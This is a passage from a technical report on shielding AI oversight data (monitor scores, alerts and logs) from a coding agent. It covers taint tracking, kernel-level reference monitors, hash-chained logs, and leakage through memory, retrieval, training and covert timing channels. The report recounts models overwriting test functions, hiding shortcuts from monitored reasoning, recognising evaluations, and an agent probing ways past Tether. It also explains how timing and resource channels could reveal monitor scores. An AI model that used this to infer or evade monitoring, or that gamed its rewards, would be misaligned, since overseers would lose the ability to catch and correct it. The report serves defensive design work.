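- It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares these. A similarity of 0.60 is normally enough.
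- It repeats the comparison of meaning on small pieces of the source, in case one relevant paragraph is buried in a long page.

If all of these fail, NeuroTaint replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision. This could detect an agent that changed its behaviour after reading an alert without repeating the alert's words. But the answer depends on another model's judgement, and Cai and colleagues say its reported confidence is not a calibrated probability.

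TaintBench, a benchmark built to test the method, has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, content controlled by an attacker is meant to reach or influence a sink. The other half have the same kinds of source and sink, but the content should have no effect. GPT-4.1 mini played the agent. Each scenario ran five times and counted as detected if a detector flagged at least three of the runs.

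| Result on TaintBench | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flows detected, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 92.1% | 50.5% |

NeuroTaint caught every flow that left matching text behind. It missed ten of the 85 flows that required comparing meaning, mostly after the agent paraphrased the content several times. It also missed three of the 40 that only the placeholder test could find. Most of its false alarms came from outputs that happened to share the source's topic or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

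The comparison is not entirely fair to FIDES, which was built to prevent flows, not to detect them afterwards. FIDES cautiously assumes that any data in the context may influence the next action, which leads to its false alarms. Its 92 misses are harder to explain. Forty of them came from four frameworks on which FIDES raised no alarms, possibly because the test set-up did not give it the flows to track. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark of unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

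The results also depend on the agent. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini, the share of intended flows that NeuroTaint detected fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model refused some of the attacks before they reached a sink. The benchmark still counts those scenarios as flows, so the undetected share includes attacks that never reached a sink as well as flows that NeuroTaint missed.

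The company could use NeuroTaint to find a forgotten connection by listing the alert store and the monitor model as sources and treating everything the coding agent does as a sink. The audit takes about a quarter of a second per unit of execution, and it doesn't slow the agent down because it runs afterwards. NeuroTaint's reports would also be oversight data, so NeuroTaint would have to run on the oversight side.

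Many of its alarms would probably be wrong. If one run in 1,000 contained a leak and the false-alarm rate were the 8% seen on TaintBench, the company would get about 80 false alarms for each leak it found. Ordinary runs may produce fewer, since Cai and colleagues designed many of TaintBench's harmless scenarios to be confusing.

A clean report from NeuroTaint is much weaker evidence than one from a sound tracker. If a sound tracker has correct labels and covers every route, its only possible mistake is to mark public data as secret. NeuroTaint can also mark secret data as public, and its report omits any source whose influence falls even slightly below a threshold.

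Its detection rate was also measured on attacks written by outsiders, who had no reason to hide an alert's influence on the agent. An agent that wanted to conceal what it had read could act on a score without mentioning it and give another plausible reason for the change. Cai and colleagues exclude hidden encodings, such as lookalike characters, from the attacks they consider. Scores are particularly hard to track because a number like "82" has almost no meaning to compare and appears in plenty of unrelated text.

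The company can use NeuroTaint's alarms to find missing or wrong labels, and then correct them at the source. It should not relabel data as public just because NeuroTaint found no influence.

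## Protecting files, processes and logs when the agent runs programs

Labels on tool calls work when each tool has a known effect, such as sending an email, but a shell command can do anything the operating system permits the agent's account to do. When the agent runs "python build.py", the harness can't detect which files the program opens or which other programs it starts. If the harness labels the output as though the command had read everything it could access, a single alert file left in the container causes all the agent's output to be labeled secret.

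A program can choose file names while it runs, so reading the script first would not always show which files it will use. More precise tracking has to follow the program's actual reads and writes, which pass through the operating system.

### What checks on tool calls miss

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 190 short histories of a coding agent, based on 38 rules from real software projects, such as a requirement to run the tests before committing code. For each rule, two histories obeyed it and three broke it, one through a plain tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless to run. FIDES and two other checks on tool calls handled the plain violations about as well as ActPlane did, but caught almost none of those hidden in scripts or files.

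ActPlane attaches its labels inside the operating-system kernel. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later reads the file. Child processes inherit their parents' labels. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the other three systems detected 34% to 40%. Many of its misses came from rules that a language model had translated too narrowly, and one round of revisions raised detection to 94.7%. ActPlane slowed the test workloads by 1.9% to 8.4%.

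These rules govern how an agent does its work, so ActPlane explains each refusal. After a detected violation, the agent complied 97.7% of the time with an explanation and 31.4% without one. The company can't explain a refusal that protects an alert, so it should expect the agent to try again more often.

A company that only wants to find leaks can use a tool that observes without blocking. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also tracks processes and files from the kernel. It marks a parent process when a marked child ends, in case the child passed something back. In one test, it reconstructed a chain of processes linked by a file that the application's own trace had missed. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

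Agent-Warden marks whatever the agent has touched. The company could instead mark the alert store and look for marked processes in the container. Because the container shares the host's kernel, this tracking can run outside the container, where the agent can't switch it off without first breaking out. But Agent-Warden tracks only processes and regular files, so it would miss an alert that arrived over the network.

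### How Tether tries a command before allowing it

Some of a program's effects become clear only when it runs, and by then it may have changed files or sent data. Tether, which researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities presented in November 2026, therefore gives each command a trial run. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, put every shell command through five steps:

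1. **Trial run.** The command runs on a disposable layer over the real file system. It can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request until the policy allows it.
2. **Tracing.** Tether records the command's system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open a file, start a program or send data.
3. **Translation.** Tether turns these calls, which can number in the thousands, into a short list of abstract actions. There are eleven kinds, including read, write, copy, delete and upload.
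4. **Checking.** Tether compares each action with the policy. If the policy allows the action, Tether updates the labels that the action affects.
5. **Commit or discard.** If every action passes, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

The label updates use Denning's join, written ⊕. Let T be the label of the agent's context and σ(f) the label of the contents of file f. When a command prints f, the text enters the context, and T becomes T ⊕ σ(f). When the agent writes text to f, σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊕ T. When a command copies f to g, σ(g) becomes σ(f) joined with a label for g's folder, and T doesn't change. An agent can therefore copy a secret file without making its context secret.

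System calls don't show which bytes a program used, so if a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes the first influenced the second. This causes some false alarms, but it avoids missing a flow just because the program rearranged the data.

Tether is a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access and that the agent can't bypass or alter. It applies fixed rules, whereas the company's monitor model judges whether an action is suspicious.

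### Following a copied alert

Sistla and colleagues illustrate Tether with an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then uploads the report again. The two uploads use the same command, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second.

The paper's example is about data theft, and this report adapts it to oversight data. A misconfigured backup has left an alert in the container at backup/alert.json. The company has labelled that path secret, notes.txt starts out public, and the policy forbids the agent from reading secret data.

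| Command | Action Tether infers | Label of notes.txt afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat notes.txt | Read notes.txt | Public | Allow |
| cp backup/alert.json notes.txt | Copy the alert to notes.txt | Secret | Allow |
| cat notes.txt | Read notes.txt | Secret | Refuse |

Tether blocks the last command before its output reaches the agent's context. The same rule would have applied if the agent had copied the alert through three temporary files, because each file would have carried the label.

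The company's own policy should also block the second command, since it forbids any flow from secret to public. Allowing the copy also lets the agent infer from the later refusal that notes.txt now holds something secret.

Tether sets its starting labels from patterns in file names and traces only the commands that the agent proposes. If the backup job copies tonight's alert to a folder that no pattern covers, the copy gets the default label, which is public in the researchers' benchmark policy. The company should make the default secret outside the folders that the agent needs or, better, keep backups of the alert store off the machine.

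### How well it worked

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding and system-administration tasks. In the adversarial runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task along with its normal work. The main results cover only runs whose actions Tether could fully trace and model.

| Result | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial runs blocked | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 |
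| Harmless runs blocked by mistake | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Out of scope because the harm lay in the meaning of the content | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| Out of scope because of background processes or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% |

Sistla and colleagues give the out-of-scope runs as shares of each benchmark, without counts. Taken at face value, these shares add up to 64.5% and 93.6%, so the perfect detection rate applies to a minority of the runs. The researchers also left out runs that they could not replay from start to finish or that needed outside services they could not imitate.

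Tether can't detect an agent adding a harmful line to a file it is supposed to edit, because the edit breaks no rule about where data may go. Tether also stops tracing when a command ends, but a background process started by that command can keep running. A database can copy a secret from one table to another without any visible file operation. Tether can block background processes and database connections altogether, but many ordinary programming tasks need them.

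Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task didn't require, and 17 involved reading sensitive or secret files. A whole-disk search opens every file it can, and Tether treats the agent as having read them all. If the company left an alert file within the agent's reach, a harmless search could trigger the same refusal.

The researchers also tested the blocking model in Claude Code's auto mode on the same runs. With its default rules, it caught 91.6% of the adversarial runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy supplied as text, it caught 89.2% and wrongly blocked 3.5%. Neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

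The comparison is somewhat tilted in Tether's favour because its policy was refined over several rounds using benchmark runs, although each task's labels were set without information about the harmful side tasks. A new company with a new policy would probably see more mistakes at first. The result on scripts, though, follows from the design, because auto mode judges the command line while Tether observes what the script does.

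### What the Lean proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved four properties that hold for any policy in the language:

- If one rule refuses an action, adding permissive rules can't reverse the refusal.
- If a policy includes another policy as a requirement, no other rule or exception can override a refusal from the required policy.
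- The order in which the rules appear makes no difference.
- A refused action leaves every label and privilege as it was.

The second property helps protect oversight data. If the company puts its ban on reading alerts in a required policy, an engineer who later adds exceptions for a difficult task can't weaken the ban by accident.

The researchers also proved that their 24-rule benchmark policy has seven properties, which hold for sequences of permitted actions of any length. One is that data labelled secret never enter the agent's context if the context held none at the start. Another is that protected system files cannot be changed, apart from listed exceptions. The company could add its log files to that protected set. Three are limits on where data can go on the network. The last two are that an agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights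 or edit most protected files.

These proofs all start from the abstract actions. If the translation from system calls misses a copy, the label will be wrong and the proofs won't apply. To find such gaps, the researchers generated random chains of file operations and compared Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also told an agent to try to bypass Tether. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed bugs, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name. These tests covered only actions within Tether's scope. Tether also relies on its tracing software, its file layer and the kernel, which would need a proof of its own.

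Even a perfect translation would not give noninterference, because Tether checks one run at a time. Suppose a script reads the alert, then writes a line to high.txt if the score is 70 or more and to low.txt otherwise. Under the paper's rules, whichever file the script writes becomes secret, and the benchmark policy allows the write. The agent then tries to read low.txt. Tether blocks the read if the score was below 70 and allows it otherwise, so the agent learns whether there was an alert. The proved statement still holds, because no secret text enters the context in either case.

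The company's ban on flows from secret to public would stop this script in both cases. It would not stop a script that reads the alert and waits one second for each point of the score before trying to print it. Tether would discard the output, but the refusal would arrive after 82 seconds, and that delay would reveal the score. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether can't guarantee noninterference or control implicit flows. Tether works best as a second defence behind a container that contains no alerts.

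### Where to keep the log

The company can't keep records apart from the agent in the same way, because the records have to describe what happens in the agent's container. The company can still choose who writes them and where they go.

Pirch and colleagues recommend protecting agent logs the way operating systems protect their own, with strict file permissions and append-only storage. On Linux, an append-only setting lets programs add to a file but not change what is already there. They would give write access to the agent's runtime, which corresponds to the harness in the example system. The harness is on the agent's side, so the company should give write access to the log collector's account instead. An administrator can remove the append-only setting, so it helps only if the agent can't gain administrator privileges.

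A separate machine gives stronger protection than a separate account. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) kept the log outside the agent's writable area and tested the sandbox with real commands. The sandbox blocked writes outside the agent's workspace, but blocked deletions only on the disk volume containing the workspace. One command deleted a decoy file on another volume with no error or warning, which a test that only tried to edit the log would have missed.

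If the collector sends each record to another machine that accepts only new entries, the agent has no log file to delete. That machine should also prevent the collector from editing old entries, because otherwise anyone who took over the collector could change them.

### Hash chains and outside anchors

A person or program with enough access to the log machine could still change the records. A hash chain helps to reveal this by storing a hash of each entry in the next one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system that runs on a different machine from the agent, each entry's hash covers the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

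hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, entry n).

Here is a chain for the example run, with invented four-character hashes. Real ones are much longer.

| Number | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the test suite | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Opened the deployment credentials | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Edited payment.py | 7be2 | d905 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Opened the setup guide", its hash will no longer be 7be2, and entry 3 will point to a hash that doesn't exist. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can change entry 2, recalculate the hashes of entries 2 and 3, and leave a valid chain. Removing entry 3 also leaves a valid, shorter chain.

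*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The log's hash chain revealed all of them except those at the last entry. Storing a combined hash for each batch of 100 entries revealed those as well. Neither method detected a fork, in which someone keeps two internally consistent histories and shows each to a different reader.

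With external anchoring, the log's owner regularly copies the latest hash to a place that an attacker on the log machine can't change. This method detected every fork in tests. If the company had stored the hash d905 elsewhere, it could have detected any rewritten log that ended in a different hash. Anchoring can't protect entries written since the last copy. With one event per second and an anchor every 100 events, an attacker could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history unnoticed.

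Where to put an anchor depends on who needs to trust the log. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient. If a customer accused the company of hiding damage done by its agent, the company's own storage would be less convincing. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any log an operator keeps in its own systems, and describes independent timestamps and public logs as foundations for outside evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events.

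An agent with internet access may be able to read a public anchor for oversight data. It could then use the timing of the anchors to estimate how many records the monitor is producing, and it could guess a short, predictable record from its hash, just as it could a score. The company should use private write-once storage unless it expects to need outside proof.

### Events that never reach the log

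A hash chain shows whether someone changed the entries after they were written, but not whether every event has an entry. For example, if the collector never records that the agent opened the credentials file between running the test suite and making the edit, every hash will still match.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries, in which a hash chain over a harness's log of its own activity flagged none of them and a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The company's collector should therefore observe the container directly, with kernel tracing for files and processes, instead of relying on the harness's reports.

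It is therefore easier to prove from a log that the agent did something wrong than that it didn't. One authentic entry is enough to show that the agent opened the credentials file. To show that the agent never opened it, the company needs a collector that would have recorded the event, and evidence that the collector was running and lost no records.

Logs can also lose entries without any attack. In Jing's tests, when two processes wrote to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records were lost. The loss rose to 21.93% with four writers and 31.32% with eight. Some lines were only partly written, and the software that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them. With one writer, the same system recorded every stage of every action, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

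The company could have this problem as soon as its agent starts parallel helper agents. At the two-writer rate, a run with 1,000 events would lose about 97 of them, and the entry about the credentials could be among them. Jing fixed the loss with a lock that lets only one process write at a time, and by forcing each record onto the disk before continuing. Repeated tests with up to eight writers lost no records, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. If the agent has to wait because the log queue is full, the delay can itself carry information.

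Another solution is to have a single collector write all the entries, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do. This also keeps the hash chain in order, since two writers that both build on entry 2 would create two versions of entry 3. The collector has to number events as they arrive, before queuing them for writing, so that a record lost in the queue leaves a gap in the numbers.

Numbering can't reveal an event that the collector never received, so the company should compare independent sources. The harness can count tool calls, and the network equipment can log connections. If the harness counts 412 calls and the collector records 409, the reviewer should treat the three missing calls as a finding, even if nobody tampered with anything. The comparison has to run on the oversight side, and the harness should not receive the result.

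Even a complete log contains text that the agent wrote, so a monitor can never fully trust what it reads.

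## Oversight data that return through memory, retrieval and training

The company keeps its records and alerts for months after a run ends. Reviewers use them to write reports, engineers use them to give advice, and whoever trains the next model uses them to find mistakes to correct. Each use can create a new copy without the original label, so a container that held no oversight data at first may receive some later.

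### One alert, three ways back

Suppose the reviewer discusses the credentials-file alert, which scored 82, with the engineer after the run. The engineer gets permission to put one comment in the next prompt: "Stay out of the deployment credentials, security flagged that last time." The policy allows this release once, but the agent saves "Security flags access to deployment credentials" in its notes for later sessions. The harness loads those notes at the start of every run, so information released for one prompt becomes permanently available to the agent.

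The second route is search. A month later, the reviewer describes the alert in an incident report and posts it on the company wiki, which the agent's search tool covers. A taint tracker could not have transferred the alert's label to the report, because a person read the alert and described it in new words. The report therefore gets the wiki's default label for new pages. The search tool then splits the report into passages and converts each passage into numbers that represent its meaning. Both the passages and the numbers need the report's label because they come from its text.

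The third route is training. A developer collects transcripts of past runs, attaches the monitor's scores, and trains the next version of the model to behave in ways that score low. Those scores then shape how the new model acts, even if it never has an alert in its context.

### Storing the label with the data

A tracker that keeps its labels only in a running program loses them when the program exits. Cai and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast in memory. Three days later, in a new session, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent copies the forecast into it. FIDES has no record of the first session, so it can't connect the report to the confidential document. NeuroTaint makes the connection because it saves the labels with the stored text and reloads them.

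NeuroTaint finds such flows after they occur, while SPA, which Girrens and Wang presented in August 2026, tries to prevent them. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent could send the money to the attacker without reading a malicious instruction.

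SPA stores each result in three parts:

- the value itself, such as the account number;
- its secrecy and integrity labels;
- a description for the planner, the model that decides what to do. It gives the data's format, the purpose of the step that produced them, what they mean, and which request they came from.

For each request, the planner writes one complete plan before any tool runs. It receives the descriptions of stored results but not their values or labels. The plan can use only six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, have an isolated model process some text, show something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list.

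A checker then works through the plan and calculates the label of every value. When a step fetches stored item a into variable x, the rule is

label(x) = label(a) ⊕ label(c),

where c is the information that determined whether the step would run. If the payment tool accepts only trusted input, the checker rejects Tuesday's plan because the account number is still labelled untrusted. The checker examines both branches of every choice, so it also covers instructions that never run. Ordinary software carries out an accepted plan exactly as written.

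SPA doesn't give the planner the reason a plan failed or request another plan, so the planner can't keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. An outside script that resubmits failed requests could make this possible again.

### What SPA's results show

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so it can't cover data that persist from one request to the next. Girrens and Wang split its 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on earlier results. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and gave the attacker the correct sequence of tools for each task.

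| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the values caused a drop of only 3.4 percentage points, while the label checks caused a further drop of 27.2 points. The checker rejected about 45% of runs. The descriptions substituted fairly well for the values. With label checks on, later plans fetched the right stored result in 89.9% of cases where one existed, or 73.4% if missing results count as failures.

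The security figures are much less informative, so the experiment measures the drawbacks of persistent labels better than their benefit. Few attacks succeeded even without label checks, and Girrens and Wang call the attack a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory. Two of the attacks recorded as successful with checks on were in runs where SPA had rejected the plan.

It also measured attackers' influence on the agent, whereas the company cares about what the agent learns. If an alert entered the store, the planner wouldn't see the score of 82, but it might see SPA's description of the alert, such as "latest security finding about credentials". SPA also replaces forbidden parts of its messages to the user with a redaction marker, which shows that something is missing.

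Planning everything in advance doesn't suit the coding agent well either, since it often has to read an error before it knows which file to edit. I would use SPA's storage but not its planner. The harness should save a label with every note, restore the label when it loads the note, and block any note that is secret or unlabeled. After a run that included a specially released comment, the safe choice is to discard all the notes the agent saved, because nobody can be sure which ones the comment influenced.

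### Why labels stop at training

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts them over many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. In a simple version, one step is

w′ = w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n,

where w is the list of weights before the step and w′ the list after it. Each g is the gradient for one of the n examples, which gives the direction of change that would increase the model's error on that example fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

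Each training step adds together the effects of its examples, and the next step starts from the result. After thousands of steps, no separate part of the model holds the alert, so there is nowhere to attach its label. Under Denning's rule, the whole model gets the join of the labels on all its training data, so a single secret transcript among a million public ones makes the model and everything it writes secret.

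This is very cautious, because one transcript may have almost no effect, but nobody can currently guarantee that by inspecting the weights. The company can either keep oversight data out of training or treat the whole model as having received it. A model trained on oversight data could still work as a monitor, but using it as the coding agent would release that data. The company should also keep a copy of the weights from before each training run, so it can restore them if it finds an alert in the training data.

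Training documents can give a model usable knowledge. Hubinger (2025) and other researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research used invented training documents or prompts to give a model knowledge of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. After further training on real coding tasks, the model hacked its rewards, attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors. An incident report that explains which actions the monitor missed could teach a future agent in a similar way.

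Removing the alert's text from a transcript may not be enough if the agent acted on the alert. In a comment on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a reader recommends treating everything a model writes under a prompt that encourages bad behaviour as contaminated, because the prompt's effect apparently survives some filtering. An alert is a different kind of text, but the same caution makes sense, so if the agent had oversight data in its context, the company should exclude the rest of that run from training.

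Even choosing which runs to train on can pass on oversight data. Suppose the company has 10,000 transcripts and removes the 2% that raised alerts. The remaining transcripts contain no alerts, but the selection depends on the monitor's verdicts and can carry up to about 1,414 bits of information about them (10,000 transcripts × 0.1414 bits each). The model probably absorbs only a small part of this, but it may be the useful part, which is what kinds of behaviour the monitor flags.

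### The case for correcting the model

The obvious objection is that it seems perverse to find bad behaviour and not train it away. *Steering RL Training* shows why developers want to use a monitor's findings in training. The paper describes rewarding a small model, Qwen3-4B, for solving programming problems. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, and without encouragement, the model learned to overwrite the function that tested its answers, and it ended up doing so 79% of the time. One remedy the paper tested was to subtract a penalty from the reward when a monitor detected the cheating.

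Training with such a penalty feeds the monitor's verdict into the model's weights. The model can lower the penalty by stopping the behaviour or by changing whatever the monitor uses to detect it, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Google had this problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these changes over the run:

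| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that the model was taking more shortcuts than before, even though it mentioned them much less in its reasoning. Anyone who watched only the reasoning might have concluded that the training was working.

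In information-flow terms, a judgement about the reasoning reached the weights by an unintended route. The policy for a training system therefore has to list both what each grader can read and where its scores go. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this comparison rests on one small run that was not part of any production model.

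The loss matters because written reasoning helps a monitor detect misbehavior. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch far more reward hacking than one that sees only actions and outputs. Even a weaker model, GPT-4o, could effectively monitor the reasoning of a stronger one.

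Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not fully protect that reasoning from training pressure. In one experiment in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning), researchers penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its answer, then checked whether the word also became rarer in its reasoning, which they had not penalised. As the title indicates, penalising the output can also change the reasoning.

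The company can correct the agent without training on verdicts or the monitor's scores. It can turn a finding into a public rule, as it can for blocks, and train on new tasks in which a simple program checks that rule. Choosing the rule still reveals something about the alert, but if the reviewer picks from a list of 16 possible rules, the choice carries at most four bits. The company should record that choice as a special release.

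This works for mistakes that someone can describe in a rule. For subtler behaviour, the monitor's judgement may be the only signal available, and a developer may reasonably decide that a better-behaved model is worth the leak. The developer should then keep a second monitor, with different rules, entirely out of training. That separation weakens if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the second monitor stops raising alerts, because each adjustment uses that monitor's verdicts.

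### What a model can infer on its own

A model's training text probably includes research papers on AI control, manuals for logging software, and public accounts of agents that misbehaved. The model could use these to predict that opening a credentials file raises an alert.

Noninterference allows such guesses but keeps them from improving. Let d be the oversight data and o what the agent observes. Bayes' rule gives

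P(d | o) = P(o | d) P(d) / P(o) = P(d),

because under noninterference P(o | d) is the same for every d and so equals P(o). An agent that was 90% sure of an alert before the run is still 90% sure after it.

A task's details can also suggest to an agent that someone is watching. For example, a tester may invent a company with a tidy file system and a conveniently placed secret, which resembles published tests more than ordinary work. In the experiments that led to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model often correctly identified alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It still often chose the misaligned action.

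Developers treat this as a current concern in recent system cards, the reports they publish about new models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which found increased signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training. Metagaming is, roughly, reasoning about the test or its grader instead of the task. Google's assessment of whether Gemini 4 Argon could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons also has a section on evaluation awareness.

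The company can't remove what a model learned before purchase, but it controls what it publishes. If an engineer's slides for a talk on the monitor include the threshold of 70, they may end up in the training data of the next model the company buys. The company should keep current settings out of anything it publishes and change any that are already public.

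## Finding and limiting covert channels through shared resources

Even if the company keeps every score out of the agent's context, files and training data, the agent and the monitor may still share a machine. If the monitor model slows the machine down while examining a suspicious action, the delay carries information to the agent. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, called such routes covert channels because nobody meant them to transfer information.

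Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking access to files is not enough, because the owner has to receive a bill and the program could encode data in the amount. The program could also vary how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, and the owner could watch the machine's speed change. Lampson pointed out that with suitable coding, the data gets through reliably as long as the program has any effect on speed, however small. Noise from other programs therefore slows this channel but doesn't close it.

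In the example system, the monitor model corresponds to the program because it holds the scores, and the agent corresponds to the owner. A block is like the bill because the company has to let it through and can only restrict its form. Shared processors, queues and caches are like the machine's speed.

Lampson's remedy, masking, lets the customer rather than the program decide what goes into each remaining channel. The operating system enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. The company could mask processor use by reserving two processor cores for the monitor and leaving them idle when the monitor has nothing to do. Because masking can slow programs and leave resources idle, Lampson also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting the channel's capacity, which is the most information it can carry. Lecture slides from UC Davis'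 *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) still teach students to establish that a channel exists and how fast it is, then eliminate it if possible and otherwise make it as slow as possible.

### Accidental leaks and cooperating monitors

A log collector that slows down under load may reveal to the agent that the monitor is busy. This is a side channel because the leak is accidental. A monitor model could instead choose its delays to send the agent a message, which would make them a covert channel in the strict sense. That might happen if the company uses one model as both agent and monitor and the two copies pursue the same unwanted goal, or if text in the agent's records persuades the monitor to help.

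An accidental leak usually carries far less than the limit on a channel's capacity, and much of that may be useless to the agent, but a cooperating monitor can use the whole capacity and pick the facts that help the agent most. The company should therefore assume cooperation wherever a language model can influence a shared resource. It can use lower estimates of leakage for simple programs whose workload no language model controls.

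### Kemmerer's resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) introduced a systematic search for covert channels. The analyst makes a table with a row for each attribute of each shared resource and a column for each operation. Attributes need separate rows because one program may see only a file's size and another only whether the file is locked. The analyst writes R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies the attribute.

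Here is a small matrix for the company's log queue, assuming that the harness waits for the collector to accept each record and that the monitor model takes longer on records with high scores. Brackets mark entries that the analyst adds in a second pass.

| Attribute | Monitor model finishes a record | Collector accepts a record | Harness returns a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | R, M | (R) | (R) |
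| Queue length | R, M | R, M | (R) |
| Time when the log call ends | | M | R |

The second pass follows indirect influence. The harness reads the time at which the log call ends. The collector modifies that time after reading the queue length, so the harness indirectly reads the queue length too. The monitor model modifies the queue length at a moment that depends on the score, so the score also gets an entry in the harness's column. The analyst repeats this step until no new entries appear. A row with both an R and an M may be a channel.

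Kemmerer gives four conditions for a timing channel. The sender and receiver must both have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, both must have access to a clock, the sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits, and they must have some way to start and stay synchronized. An accidental leak needs no agreement between the parties, so the company should ignore the last condition when it looks for side channels.

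Timing channels are easy to overlook because a language model has no clock and can detect a delay only when a time or duration enters its context. But commands can print the time, test suites often report how long they took, and a time limit turns a long delay into an error message.

For each suspicious entry, Kemmerer allows four conclusions: the sender and receiver already have a permitted channel, the entry gives no useful information, the sender and receiver are the same process, or a potential channel exists. The third applies when the agent fills the disk with its own files and then sees that the disk is full.

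The first conclusion is too lenient for the company. In Kemmerer's example, the permitted channel lets one process write a file that the other can read, so a hidden route adds nothing. The company permits only a few fixed signals, such as a block, so a hidden route that carried the score would reveal much more than those signals do.

### Resources in the example system

| Resource | How the oversight side changes it | How the agent could observe it | What it might reveal |
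|---|---|---|---|
| Disk space | The collector and alert store write to a shared disk | Free-space figures, failed writes | How much the monitor records |
| Log queue | The monitor model empties it quickly or slowly | A delay or error on a tool call | Whether recent actions needed closer study |
| Processor time | The monitor's programs compete with the container | Commands take longer | When the monitor is busy |
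| Model-server cache | The monitor model's prompts fill it | Faster replies, cache figures | Whether the monitor used the same opening text |
| Batching | The monitor's requests join the agent's batch | Slower replies, occasionally different text | How many requests the monitor makes |
| Rate limits | The monitor uses up a shared allowance | Remaining-allowance figures, refused requests | How much the monitor has read |
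| Error codes | Oversight components fail in different ways | The code itself | Which component failed |

Several of these have simple fixes. The company can give the oversight side its own disk and its own account with the model provider, and it can make the harness return the same code for every internal error.

A technical bulletin for Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, describes the classic storage channel, in which one process fills a system-wide table and a less privileged process checks whether the table is full. Kemmerer notes that a written design can treat a list as endless, so a table's size limit may not show up until someone examines the finished program. The company should therefore fill in the matrix from the design and again from the code. Even then, Kemmerer says the method increases confidence without guaranteeing that the analyst has found every channel. The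 method also assumes a single processor running one process at a time, which is far simpler than a modern model server.

### Caches and batches on a model server

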